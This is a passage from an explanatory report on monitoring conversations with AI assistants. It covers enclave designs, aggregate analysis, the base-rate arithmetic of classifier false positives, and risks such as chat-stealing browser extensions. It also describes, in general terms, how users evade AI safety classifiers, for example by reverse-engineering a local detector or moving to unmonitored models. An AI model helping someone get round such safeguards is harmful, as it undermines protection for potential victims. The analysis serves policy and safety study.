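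The public log has had problems too. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May. In 30 of them, the counter that should go up with every new entry was still at its starting value, and the other ten sections had never been started. Meta's design paper describes weekly releases of some of this software, so the counters should have moved. This suggests that the outside check on Meta was not working properly when the product launched, though, as TechRepublic points out, it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

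It is unclear how many people can use Incognito Chat. Meta said in May that it would roll out "over the coming months", and its launch page still had that wording on 19 August, according to TechRepublic. The first version handles only text.

### Moderating what the provider cannot read

Christakis and Swire summarize the main objection to all this as "cannot read, cannot moderate". OpenAI and Anthropic rely on reviewers, bans and referrals, all of which require somebody at the company to have the text.

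They answer that a good deal of moderation can still happen inside the enclave. The model can refuse a request, and a classifier can force a refusal even when the model would have answered. If a user seems suicidal, the assistant can direct them to help. If a user keeps trying to get around the safeguards, the system can block them for a while. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, also told reporters that the assistant will steer the user towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely", according to Good Morning America. Meta chooses these rules in advance and never finds out when they are applied.

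It is unclear how a block could last if the enclave keeps no data. The phone sends the conversation back each time, so the enclave could count the refusals in it. But closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito session and wipes its context, which would presumably reset the count. The app could instead store the block on the phone, but a determined user might be able to remove it.

Because the enclave forgets each session, it is also poorly suited to detecting anything that develops slowly. Martin's questions were spread over nine evenings, which in Incognito Chat would be at least nine separate sessions. His question about schools would look harmless because the enclave would have no record of the separation or of his earlier question about tracking a phone. A monitor on the phone that kept a running note could connect the questions. The phone could also send such a note to the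 enclave with each question, but it would then have to store a list of someone's most worrying remarks, with all the risks that involves.

### What goes missing

Without human review, nobody can correct the classifier. A BBC story on the launch, carried by MyJoyOnline, reports Cathcart as saying that Meta AI would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal. That will produce more mistaken refusals, and Meta has designed the system so that the company cannot see them. Still, a mistaken refusal harms a user much less than a mistaken report. The novelist who asks about poisons has to look them up elsewhere, but nobody reads her draft or closes her account.

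The drawback is more serious when the classifier is right. If a user describes a plan to attack a school, the enclave can only refuse to help. Christakis and Swire expect the police to object that Meta has ruled out referrals of the kind OpenAI failed to make before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They think the police have plenty of other evidence, such as location records, device metadata and cloud backups. That is a fair point about investigating a known suspect, but it is weaker for a tip-off, since the police have no reason to look at a person's location records until something draws their attention to that person.

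Meta also loses much of its ability to learn from failures. Providers use real conversations to adjust their safeguards and find unusual cases, and Christakis and Swire expect this work to become slower and less precise. Users can report an exchange, which sends it to Meta in readable form. But the failures Meta most needs to know about are among the least likely to be reported, because a user who wanted a harmful answer and got one will not report it, and neither will a user who believes a delusion the assistant encouraged.

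The same goes for anyone who investigates afterwards. The security expert Alan Woodward told the BBC that he thought questions to an AI should stay private, but he saw a risk that nobody would be accountable for the answers. If a user died, the family might have no way to find out what the assistant had said. WhatsApp users can generate a report of what they have sent to Private Processing and what came back, but it is off by default and leaves out messages that are no longer available. (Not knowing may also protect Meta in court, because many of the lawsuits against providers turn on what the company knew.)

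This is a particular problem for checking the assistant rather than the user. In an ordinary encrypted chat, people write both sides, but in Incognito Chat, as Christakis and Swire observe, the provider produces half of the conversation and cannot inspect it. A classifier in the enclave can examine the replies, but Meta chose that classifier, and nobody outside the enclave can see how often it finds something wrong.

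### OpenAI's plan for exceptions

While fighting the court order to hand over twenty million chats, OpenAI said its long-term plans included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", which would make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes the announcement and interprets it as a plan to use enclaves, since a model cannot answer a message that stays encrypted.

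OpenAI also said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. "A small, highly vetted team of human reviewers" might see a conversation, but only in grave cases, for example if a life was at risk or a user was planning an attack on people or computers. Unlike Meta's enclave, OpenAI's would therefore let some conversations out.

That would restore referrals and some human review. It would also make the classifier far more powerful, because it would decide which private conversations a stranger could read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* raises the question of what would stop a provider from widening the criteria once such an exit existed. The post suggests that the enclave itself should publish how often the exit opens, in a form outsiders can verify. Attestation could also help, because a phone could refuse to connect unless the server was running a particular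 version of the classifier. That is a firmer commitment than a privacy policy. But if the classifier were secret, its fingerprint would prove only that it had not changed. Outsiders would need to examine the classifier itself to know what could trigger a report.

OpenAI still seems to be working this out. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, called the subject "an open area of exploration" in the summary of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer cannot reconsider a decision about a conversation that no longer exists. The nearest thing to a release so far is the system that OpenAI previewed for business customers in August 2026, which sends the company a narrow safety signal and withholds the text. This system is not an encrypted version of ChatGPT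 for the public.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), a study of assistants built into encrypted messaging apps, offers a strict test of whether an exit of this kind would break the encryption. Outsiders should be unable to learn anything about the content, even the first letter of a message or whether it contains a certain word. A safety flag fails this test, even if it is a single bit, because it reveals something about the content to the recipient. A refusal that only the user sees can pass, provided that the enclave really is closed to the company.

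Knodel and colleagues also recommend that apps process messages on the user's own device whenever possible. If the content has to go elsewhere, it should be used only to fulfil that user's requests, and AI features should generally stay off until the user opts in. A monitor that reports to someone else fits these rules poorly, even if it runs on the user's phone. Knodel and colleagues care less about where the classifier runs than about whether it discloses anything about the message.

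Their standard is perhaps too strict for an assistant like ChatGPT. Users of a messaging app already have a promise that nobody else can read what they write, and a group chat includes messages from friends who may never have agreed to involve an AI. ChatGPT's users have no such promise. An encrypted ChatGPT with a narrow exception would still be much more private than the current version.

### Studying groups of conversations

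A provider can also look for patterns across a large number of conversations instead of judging each one. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

Clio first has a model describe a few aspects of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together, and groups them into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster based on samples from it. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from broad categories like writing assistance to narrow ones like help with a dark comedy.

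The instruction to omit private details is the first of four protections. Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the cluster summaries is also told to leave out private information, and another model removes any summary that still contains some. "Private" covers anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. This result is experimental, and they considered a mathematical guarantee of privacy difficult to apply to summaries written in ordinary language.

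Clio is also fairly accurate and cheap. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

It is useful for safety work because it can find things nobody thought to look for. It uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. No single conversation would have revealed the network, so a monitor on one device would have missed it.

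Clio can also check the other detectors. Its ratings of how concerning each cluster was had a correlation of 0.71 with the scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Clusters where the two sets of ratings disagree point to harmless subjects that the classifiers flag too often and harmful ones that they miss.

However, Clio protects users from Anthropic's analysts, not from Anthropic itself. It needs readable conversations, and Anthropic could ban the spammers only because it could trace a cluster back to its accounts. Anthropic's separate account-level summaries are more useful for catching someone, but they don't hide each person in a crowd. Clio's minimum cluster size does, but it also excludes the conversation of one person planning something unusual.

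A provider could in theory run something like Clio inside an enclave and let out only the cluster summaries. The enclave would then have to hold many people's conversations at once, which Meta's design rules out by keeping nothing. (Phones could instead send in statistics that hide each person's contribution.)

### Phone, enclave or crowd

The table compares a monitor on the phone with Meta's enclave and Anthropic's Clio.

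| | Monitor on the phone | Enclave (Meta) | Aggregate analysis (Clio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the detector? | The company that updates the app or operating system | Meta, though the change should appear in a log | Anthropic |
| Who sees the verdict? | The owner, or whoever the phone reports to | The user, as a refusal | Anthropic's analysts, for groups of conversations |
| Who can tamper with it? | The owner, or malware on the phone | A Meta insider, or someone with physical access to the server | An Anthropic insider |
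| What must the user trust? | The software and every later update | The chips, Meta's unpublished models, and Fastly and Cloudflare not to collude with Meta | Anthropic's handling of readable text, and the models that remove private details |

For an assistant that runs in the cloud, the enclave is usually the better place to stop a dangerous answer. The text has to go there anyway, the classifier can be as large as the provider is willing to pay for, and users can't switch it off, so they can only try to get past it by changing what they write. A phone is better suited to keeping a record of its owner's earlier conversations, and researchers can extract its classifier and study it. Checking on the phone is also the only option when the assistant runs there.

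None of the three can alert someone outside the conversation to one dangerous person without giving up some of that person's privacy. A provider that wants referrals has to disclose some information, whether the classifier runs in a data centre or on Martin's device, so the classifier's error rate matters a great deal.

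## How often would it flag innocent people?

If a monitor looked for something rare, such as planning for an attack, nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent, even if the monitor was very accurate. Three numbers determine the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain what the monitor looks for. The detection rate is the share of those conversations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

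### The arithmetic of rare threats

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. The monitor correctly flags a share b × d of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f, so:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with AI assistants, and one in a million is a real threat. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 threats and wrongly flag about a million harmless conversations, so about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

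The monitor works well in the sense that a flagged conversation is about 900 times more likely to be a threat than one picked at random. But only one in a million conversations is a threat, so a flagged one still has only about a 0.09% chance of being one.

Better detection would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the monitor caught every threat, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. That share depends mainly on the false positive rate, which would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million before half the flags were correct.

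Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same monitor and a billion conversations:

| Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | about 1 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | about 1 million | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | about 1 million | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | about 1 million | almost half |

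People presumably talk about suicide much more often than they plan attacks, so a monitor with the same error rates for both could be useful for detecting suicide talk and nearly useless for detecting attack planning. A provider that published a single precision figure for everything it monitors would hide this difference.

### Waiting for several flags

One remedy is to act only when a user has collected several flags, as Apple planned to do with its threshold of 30 photos. Suppose the threshold is three flags in a month, each user has 100 conversations a month, and every harmless conversation has the same 0.1% chance of a false flag, regardless of what happened in the others. About 9.5% of users would then get at least one false flag, but only about 0.015% would get at least three. With a billion users, the threshold would reduce the number facing action over false flags from about 95 million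 a month to about 150,000.

This is a large improvement, though most of the people flagged would still be innocent. If 1,000 of the billion were real threats and each had three dangerous conversations that month, the monitor would flag about 750 of them, and about one flagged person in 200 would be a real threat. The threshold would also miss almost everyone who had only one dangerous conversation.

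The bigger problem is the assumption that errors are independent. It fails for someone like the crime novelist, whose subject repeatedly triggers the classifier. If it wrongly flags 2% of her conversations, she can expect two false flags a month and has about a 32% chance of getting at least three. Even if the count restarts every month, she is 99% likely to reach the threshold at least once in a year.

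A small number of people like her could account for most of the mistakes. If one user in a thousand had a 2% error rate, about 323,000 of these users would reach the threshold each month, more than twice as many as all the other innocent users combined. The overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.102%, so a company that looked only at the average would not notice the problem.

Three flags are strong evidence only if they have different causes. A provider could therefore count all of a user's flags on one topic as a single flag. That would protect the novelist, but also a poisoner who asked only about poison. Exempting all fiction would be no better. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) points out that people hide malicious requests inside fictional scenarios, role-play and educational questions.

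### What the best detectors achieve

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most recent measurements. It tests the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built to detect people using its model, Beam, for cyberattacks. Instead of text, the probe takes the model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word. Because the model has already done most of the interpretation, the probe can be tiny, with about 350,000 parameters.

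The test material was records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each passage. They set both to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. (A language model had decided which passages were harmful, so these scores partly measure agreement with that model.)

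The probe would easily fit on a phone, but a phone cannot use this method if the assistant runs in the cloud, because it receives the assistant's words and not its activations. A probe could run on the phone if the assistant ran there too, or a provider could put one inside an enclave.

An error rate of 5.44% would be far too high for general use, but the harmless sessions in that test were unusually challenging. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 wrongly flagged one (0.03%). The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any word. Still, the 0.1% in the worked example falls between them, so it is a reasonable guess for a good detector. It may be too low for a detector that runs on a phone. LiteLMGuard, the small phone classifier, had an error rate of 2.92%,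 which would mean about 29 million false flags in a billion conversations.

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity, and it flagged 5.73% of them. With this monitor, security professionals are in the same position as the novelist, because these questions were about ten times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary programmer's session. If each of a security professional's conversations had a 5.73% chance of being flagged, someone who had 100 in a month would have about a 93% chance of getting at least three false flags.

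#### Fewer false alarms, more misses

A company can reduce false flags by making the monitor stricter about what it counts as harmful, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. The same test included 1,000 harmful requests. On the looser of two settings, Kimi K3 caught 75.5% of them and wrongly flagged 2.93% of the harmless questions. On the stricter setting, it caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged one of the 750 harmless questions (0.13%).

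For rare threats, flags are right far more often on the stricter setting. If one request in a million were harmful, about one flag in 39,000 would be right on the looser setting and about one in 2,300 on the stricter one. The exact improvement is uncertain because it is based on a single mistaken flag. But a company that wanted most of its flags to be right would need a much stricter setting still, and would then miss many of the people it was looking for.

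#### How anyone would know

These tests are too small to verify a false positive rate of one in 1.1 million. On the strictest setting, Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues calculate that its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would produce 1.2 million false flags in a billion conversations.

By a common rule of thumb, if a test of n cases produces no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that a monitor wrongly flagged fewer than one conversation in 1.1 million, a company would need to run it on about 3.3 million harmless conversations without a false flag. The company would also have to be sure that all of them were harmless, and people often disagree about that.

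### Evidence from photo and message scanning

Companies have scanned photos and messages for child abuse for years, which provides some real-world evidence. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects figures from five companies that did this voluntarily. In 2024, Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified a little over 26,000 as abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. A base rate of one in a million is therefore plausible, although dangerous conversations may be more or less common than illegal pictures.

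Scanning can work at such a low base rate because hash matching produces so few false matches. The Commission mentions a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools. At that rate, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would probably have produced no false matches. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those items would have produced 9.6 million false flags, mixed in with the 26,000 real ones.

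Three of the companies gave the Commission a meaningful error figure, but each measured something different:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that a reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items it acted on |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |

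These are percentages of the flags, not of everything the companies scanned, so they aren't comparable to the 0.1% in the worked example. Google's 0.54% means that ten of its 1,834 matches were wrong, a precision of over 99%.

Meta's figure is a minimum, because a flag counts as correct whenever the user did not appeal. In 2024, users appealed about 76,900 decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800 of them. Microsoft reversed decisions on 34 items but said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. LinkedIn identified three images in two years and reported zero errors.

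Yubo is the closest comparison to a conversation monitor because it uses classifiers to look for grooming and new abuse images, neither of which hash matching can find. Its 13% error rate is much worse than Google's but much better than the worked example would predict. This may be because grooming is more common on a social app than attack planning is in chats with an assistant. If about one conversation in 135 were a real case, a monitor that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would be right about 87% of the conversations it flagged. Or Yubo may flag only the most blatant cases and miss many others. The Commission gives no detection rate, so there is no way to tell.

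Critics and supporters of scanning have both used this report. The Commission concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags as abuse material. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, a critique of the Commission's findings, objects to "significant error rates". That description fits Yubo's classifiers but not Google's hash matching. Breyer's point that the Commission could not connect the scanning to convictions is better supported.

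#### What reaches the police

Even a correct match does not always involve a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, gets most of its reports of this kind from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. The BKA received 205,728 reports from the centre in 2024, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and about 48% were not, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse. The proportion was similar in 2023, with 89,336 relevant reports according to the Bundestag (2025), out of 180,287 by the Commission's count. In June 2026, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them irrelevant, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026).

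Meister calls the irrelevant half false reports, which overstates the software's errors, because a company may correctly identify a picture that breaks its American rules but is legal in Germany. The person in the picture may not care much about that distinction, though. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament whom Meister quotes, complains that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, whom scanning is supposed to protect.

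The volume is a problem for the police too. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said it sent about 16,000 cases on to state authorities from the 205,000 reports in 2024. Some cases probably combined several reports, so the other 189,000 were not necessarily useless. heise online describes BKA officials as overwhelmed, though they were dealing with fewer than 600 reports a day.

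#### Mistakes that got through

Some innocent people lose their accounts before anyone corrects the error. In 2024, 216 users in the EU appealed after Google suspended them over suspected abuse material, and Google reinstated 19. Yubo restored about 50 accounts in 2023.

The police also make mistakes. Meister (June 2026) reported in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the BKA had accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of which appears to have been a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the error only after Meister asked about it. Anyone could have caught this mistake by opening the links, but someone who receives only a label and a name from a phone has no material to check.

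### What AI providers publish

AI providers publish many test results for their classifiers, but very little about how often those classifiers wrongly flag real users. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the criteria for referring users to the police, the number of referrals and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

The closest thing to a live error rate is the share of Anthropic's bans that were overturned, about 0.4% in the first half of 2026. This figure has the same flaw as Meta's. OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't show how many were justified.

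Providers could fix much of this without revealing anyone's conversations by publishing, for each kind of harm, how many conversations they scanned, how many they flagged and how many of the flags a reviewer confirmed. Anyone could then estimate the precision and the false positive rate. To estimate how many threats the monitor missed, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, so some innocent people would lose their privacy. A monitor that only warned the user would be harder to assess, because the provider would not even know the number of flags unless the phone sent it.

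### Would human review solve the problem?

One reply is that a person reads the flagged conversations and dismisses the mistakes, so most innocent people never suffer any consequences. This is largely true of the system OpenAI describes, and it is a good reason not to treat a million false flags as a million false accusations.

If each review took five minutes, a million flags a day would need about 10,400 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 14,600 reviewers working five days a week. Hiring that many is possible, since Abelson and colleagues put the number of moderators at Facebook alone at 15,000. But each reviewer would read 96 conversations a day and find a real threat only about once every twelve working days, so clicking "dismiss" could easily become a habit.

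The reviewers would also make mistakes. Suppose they upheld 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, which would be excellent work. They would refer 810 real threats to the police each day, along with 10,000 innocent people, so only about one referral in 13 would be right.

Reviewers might do worse than that on difficult cases. Ferrao and colleagues took prompts that a classifier had found hard to call and asked people to judge whether each was harmful. Agreement between the annotators was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their judgements matched the dataset's original labels for only 72% of the prompts. These annotators saw only the prompt, whereas a provider's reviewers would have more training and could see more of the conversation. But the cases a classifier gets wrong are often hard for people too. A tired reviewer might misjudge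 the novelist's question about poison for the same reasons a classifier does.

A second automated check could remove many of the false flags before anyone read them. If it also caught 90% of threats, wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations and made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 1,000 false flags would remain, alongside 810 correct ones. Precision would be 45%, and a small team could review every flag. This is the best argument that false flags can be kept manageable, but like the three-flag threshold, it assumes that mistakes are independent. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the novelist may set off both. A much larger model that reads the whole conversation might do better, but a phone would struggle to run one, and sending the conversation to a server would give up some of the privacy that local monitoring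 is meant to provide.

Human review intrudes on privacy even when it works perfectly. With a million false flags a day, strangers would read about 365 million harmless conversations a year. These would be the ones that sounded alarming, which are probably among the conversations people would most want to keep private.

#### Choosing a milder response

A provider can also limit the harm by doing less when the monitor raises a flag. In the worked example, the monitor raises about 1,100 false flags for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if its benefit in one real case outweighs its harm to about 1,100 innocent people.

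A warning that appears only on the user's own screen could pass this test. At a 0.1% error rate, someone who has 100 conversations a month would see a mistaken warning about once every ten months. The novelist would see two a month, which is annoying but bearable. Suspending accounts automatically would fail badly, because almost one user in ten would lose their account within a month. Sending the police to 1,100 innocent people's homes to find one real threat would be even worse.

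But a milder response, such as a warning, does less good when the monitor is right, because a person planning an attack can close it. Warnings suit suicide risk and delusions better. These are probably also more common than attack planning, so a larger share of the warnings would be correct.

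## Can it be evaded, or turned against its owner?

A local monitor runs on a machine controlled by the person it checks, such as their own phone. That person can take the monitor apart to look for a way past it, whereas someone trying to get past a monitor on a provider's server can only send it messages and see what happens. The owner is also the one who suffers if the monitor has a security flaw or somebody else gains control of it.

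### Getting away from the monitor

The easiest way to avoid a monitor is to use an assistant that doesn't have one. Abelson and colleagues thought that motivated groups would leave a messaging app that scanned their messages, but that most people would stay because a messaging app is useless without their friends on it. An AI assistant is easier to leave. Martin, the separated father, could switch to a different one without persuading anyone to come with him.

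Someone who wants to avoid monitoring could also run a model at home. The developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it without a provider. A home computer can't run the largest models, but a smaller one may well be good enough for harassment or fraud. Someone trying to design a deadly virus would have more reason to want the most capable assistant, which will usually run in the cloud, where the provider can check conversations on its own server.

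The owner of a phone can study the detector on it. Outsiders reverse-engineered Apple's NeuralHash in barely two weeks, using a copy already in the iPhone's software. According to Abelson and colleagues, research has found that people with access to a detector's model can get virtually any content past it.

When offenders leave, the remaining flags become less reliable. In the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, about one flag in 1,100 was right. If the people behind half of the threats switched to something unmonitored, the number of correct flags would halve while the number of false ones stayed the same, because harmless users have no reason to move. Only about one flag in 2,200 would then be right.

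### Careless offenders

Many offenders don't take even simple precautions, and a monitor could still catch them. The best evidence comes from scanning for child abuse images. In 2021, according to Levy and Robinson, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the US clearinghouse and referred 20,038 of them to local police. That year, more than 6,500 people in the UK were arrested or went to the police voluntarily over offences related to child abuse.

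Levy and Robinson could not show how many of those cases the reports caused, since a report might start an investigation or only add to one. But the reports suggest that many people share illegal pictures on services that scan for them. Anthropic's thousands of hash-matching reports show that some people also do this with AI assistants.

These figures leave out everyone who had already moved somewhere safer, so they can't show what share of offenders is careless. People who swap pictures may also be less cautious than people who are planning an attack. A new monitor on everyone's phone would get a lot of publicity, which would warn some of the people it was meant to catch.

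Making evasion harder might still help with people who act on impulse. A man furious with his ex-wife at midnight may not stop to install another model. That is plausible, but the British figures don't test it. The case for monitoring is weakest for organised, patient attackers, who have the most reason to plan around it and could do the most damage.

### Secrecy or scrutiny

Security engineers generally prefer to publish their designs. An encryption method can be public because its strength comes from a key that each user keeps secret and can change. A detector has no such key, so publishing what it flags and what it lets through gives offenders the information they need to avoid it. The public needs the same information to judge whether the detector is fair.

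If the company keeps the detector secret, the novelist can't find out why her poison chapters keep triggering it. Outsiders also can't easily check whether it treats some groups worse than others. Abelson and colleagues give the example of a filter that recognizes Albanian slang for drugs and guns but was trained on little ordinary Albanian text. It might wrongly flag many Albanian speakers, and anyone outside the company would struggle to prove it.

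When a model is trained to detect abuse images, the law gives a reason to keep it secret. Publishing the training pictures would be a crime, and attackers can sometimes extract training examples from a model, so Abelson and colleagues conclude that the model can't be public either. This reason mostly doesn't apply to threats or self-harm in text, and developers have already published several text classifiers, including Qwen3Guard. Extraction would still be a privacy problem if a provider trained a classifier on its users' real conversations. For most text, the main argument for secrecy is that it makes evasion harder, but the NeuralHash episode suggests that it wouldn't do so for long.

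A company could instead show the detector to a few trusted auditors. This would help, but auditors can miss things even with full access. Robert Morris, the chief scientist of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, was certain that the agency could find any back door in a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. According to Abelson and colleagues, his elite team then failed to find the traps that James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories had hidden in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. A classifier with hundreds of millions of parameters is much harder to inspect, and someone can hide unwanted behaviour in it during training. The auditors would also have to start again after every update.

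Abelson and colleagues knew of only one real defence against someone extracting a model's training data, which was to keep the model on a server and cut off anyone whose queries looked like an attempt. That would protect the detector, but the checking would no longer be local.

#### Locking the device

A company could also protect the monitor by preventing people from changing the software on their own devices. High-end phones already make this fairly difficult. A provider could go further and refuse to answer until remote attestation confirmed that the phone's monitor was intact.

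That wouldn't work for a model running at home, because there is no provider to demand the proof. Instead, the operating system would have to block any AI software that the manufacturer hadn't approved. Programmers, security researchers and people who install their own operating systems would lose control of their own machines, and a determined offender could still avoid the block by keeping an old laptop.

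A monitor built into the operating system is also very powerful. Abelson and colleagues compare it to the software that police with a warrant put on a suspect's phone. That software can copy everything on the device, record passwords and turn on the microphone. The owner of a locked-down device couldn't remove the monitor.

### Software that reads every chat

People already want to get hold of other people's AI conversations. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly found browser extensions (add-on programs for browsers) that secretly collected these conversations.

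The largest case, Urban VPN Proxy, is also the most relevant because its publisher claimed that it protected users' privacy. The free browser extension had about six million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge. Koi, a security firm, found that it copied every prompt and reply on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants, and that seven more extension listings from the same publisher contained the same code. The eight listings had over eight million users in total. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker and stated in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes".

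Urban VPN advertised a feature called "AI protection", which checked prompts for personal data and warned users before they sent it. The extension was therefore sold partly as a local monitor that worked for its owner. Koi found that the collection continued even when users turned off the warnings or disconnected the VPN. The only way to stop it was to uninstall the extension.

Many users installed the extension before it collected AI chats. The publisher added the code to do so in an update on 9 July 2025, and browsers install such updates automatically. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which it says it awards only after its staff have reviewed an extension. Critics of client-side scanning warn about this danger from later updates, and here neither the store's review nor the users' own caution prevented it.

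OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar, one with over 600,000 users and one with over 300,000. They asked for permission to collect anonymous analytics, then sent complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to a remote server every 30 minutes. Microsoft detected activity from the extensions at more than 20,000 organisations, and found that updates switched collection back on for people who had declined it. Neither extension is in Chrome's store any more, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

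New cases kept appearing in 2026. In March, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) exposed a supposed ad blocker for ChatGPT that copied users' conversations to a private Discord channel. In June, the research group MalExt Sentry found two working ad blockers, with around 90,000 users between them, that recorded chats on eight AI platforms (Notebookcheck, 2026). Their operator could add new platforms remotely without issuing an update, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). In July, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported on a "prompt optimizer" with about 100,000 users that took chats from nine platforms.

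Most AI extensions are probably not doing this, but one popular extension that does can expose millions of people. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 AI extensions launched between January and mid-September 2025 and identified 154 previously unreported malicious ones, just under 3%.

Some of the stolen text ends up for sale. SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* reports that Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, ran 205 searches on a commercial database of chats and retrieved about 490 prompts from at least 435 people. The database replaced users' identities with codes but kept the conversations in full, including names, birth dates and patient data that healthcare workers had pasted in.

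Conversations can also leak without any extra software, so a monitor would add to an existing problem. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 42 AI chat services and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts.

#### Would an official monitor be safer?

Apple or OpenAI would presumably guard a monitor much better than the publisher of a free ad blocker would. But they would also install it on far more devices, so a single flaw would expose far more people. Owners might also be unable to uninstall it.

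Governments have already imposed software of this kind, with poor results. From 2009, China required every PC sold in the country to include Green Dam, a program it advertised as a pornography filter. The program also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. According to Abelson and colleagues, its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. In 2015, South Korea told phone companies to install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) notes concerns that the registration process collected real names, ID numbers and phone numbers, which could be used for surveillance.

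Green Dam was an unusually bad program, and modern phones isolate apps from each other in ways that a 2009 PC did not. A monitor inside a single assistant's app could expose much less than one in the operating system. It would still have access to every conversation in that app, and the extension cases show that there are buyers for such conversations.

### Planting something to get a person flagged

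Tests of a monitor's error rate usually assume that nobody is trying to cause false flags. But Abelson and colleagues point out that people already harass journalists by sending them child abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the police. If a monitor made reports automatically, the harasser would only need to send the images. A harasser with a copy of the detector on their own phone could also test which harmless-looking material would set it off.

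Levy and Robinson reply that several independent checks take place before anyone refers a case to the police. This is a good answer if the planted item is an innocent picture that happens to match the list, since a reviewer can see that it is innocent, but it is less reassuring if the planted item is a conversation. If someone with access to Martin's tablet typed a few threats into his assistant during the custody dispute, a reviewer would see threats from Martin's account, and nothing in the text would show who had written them.

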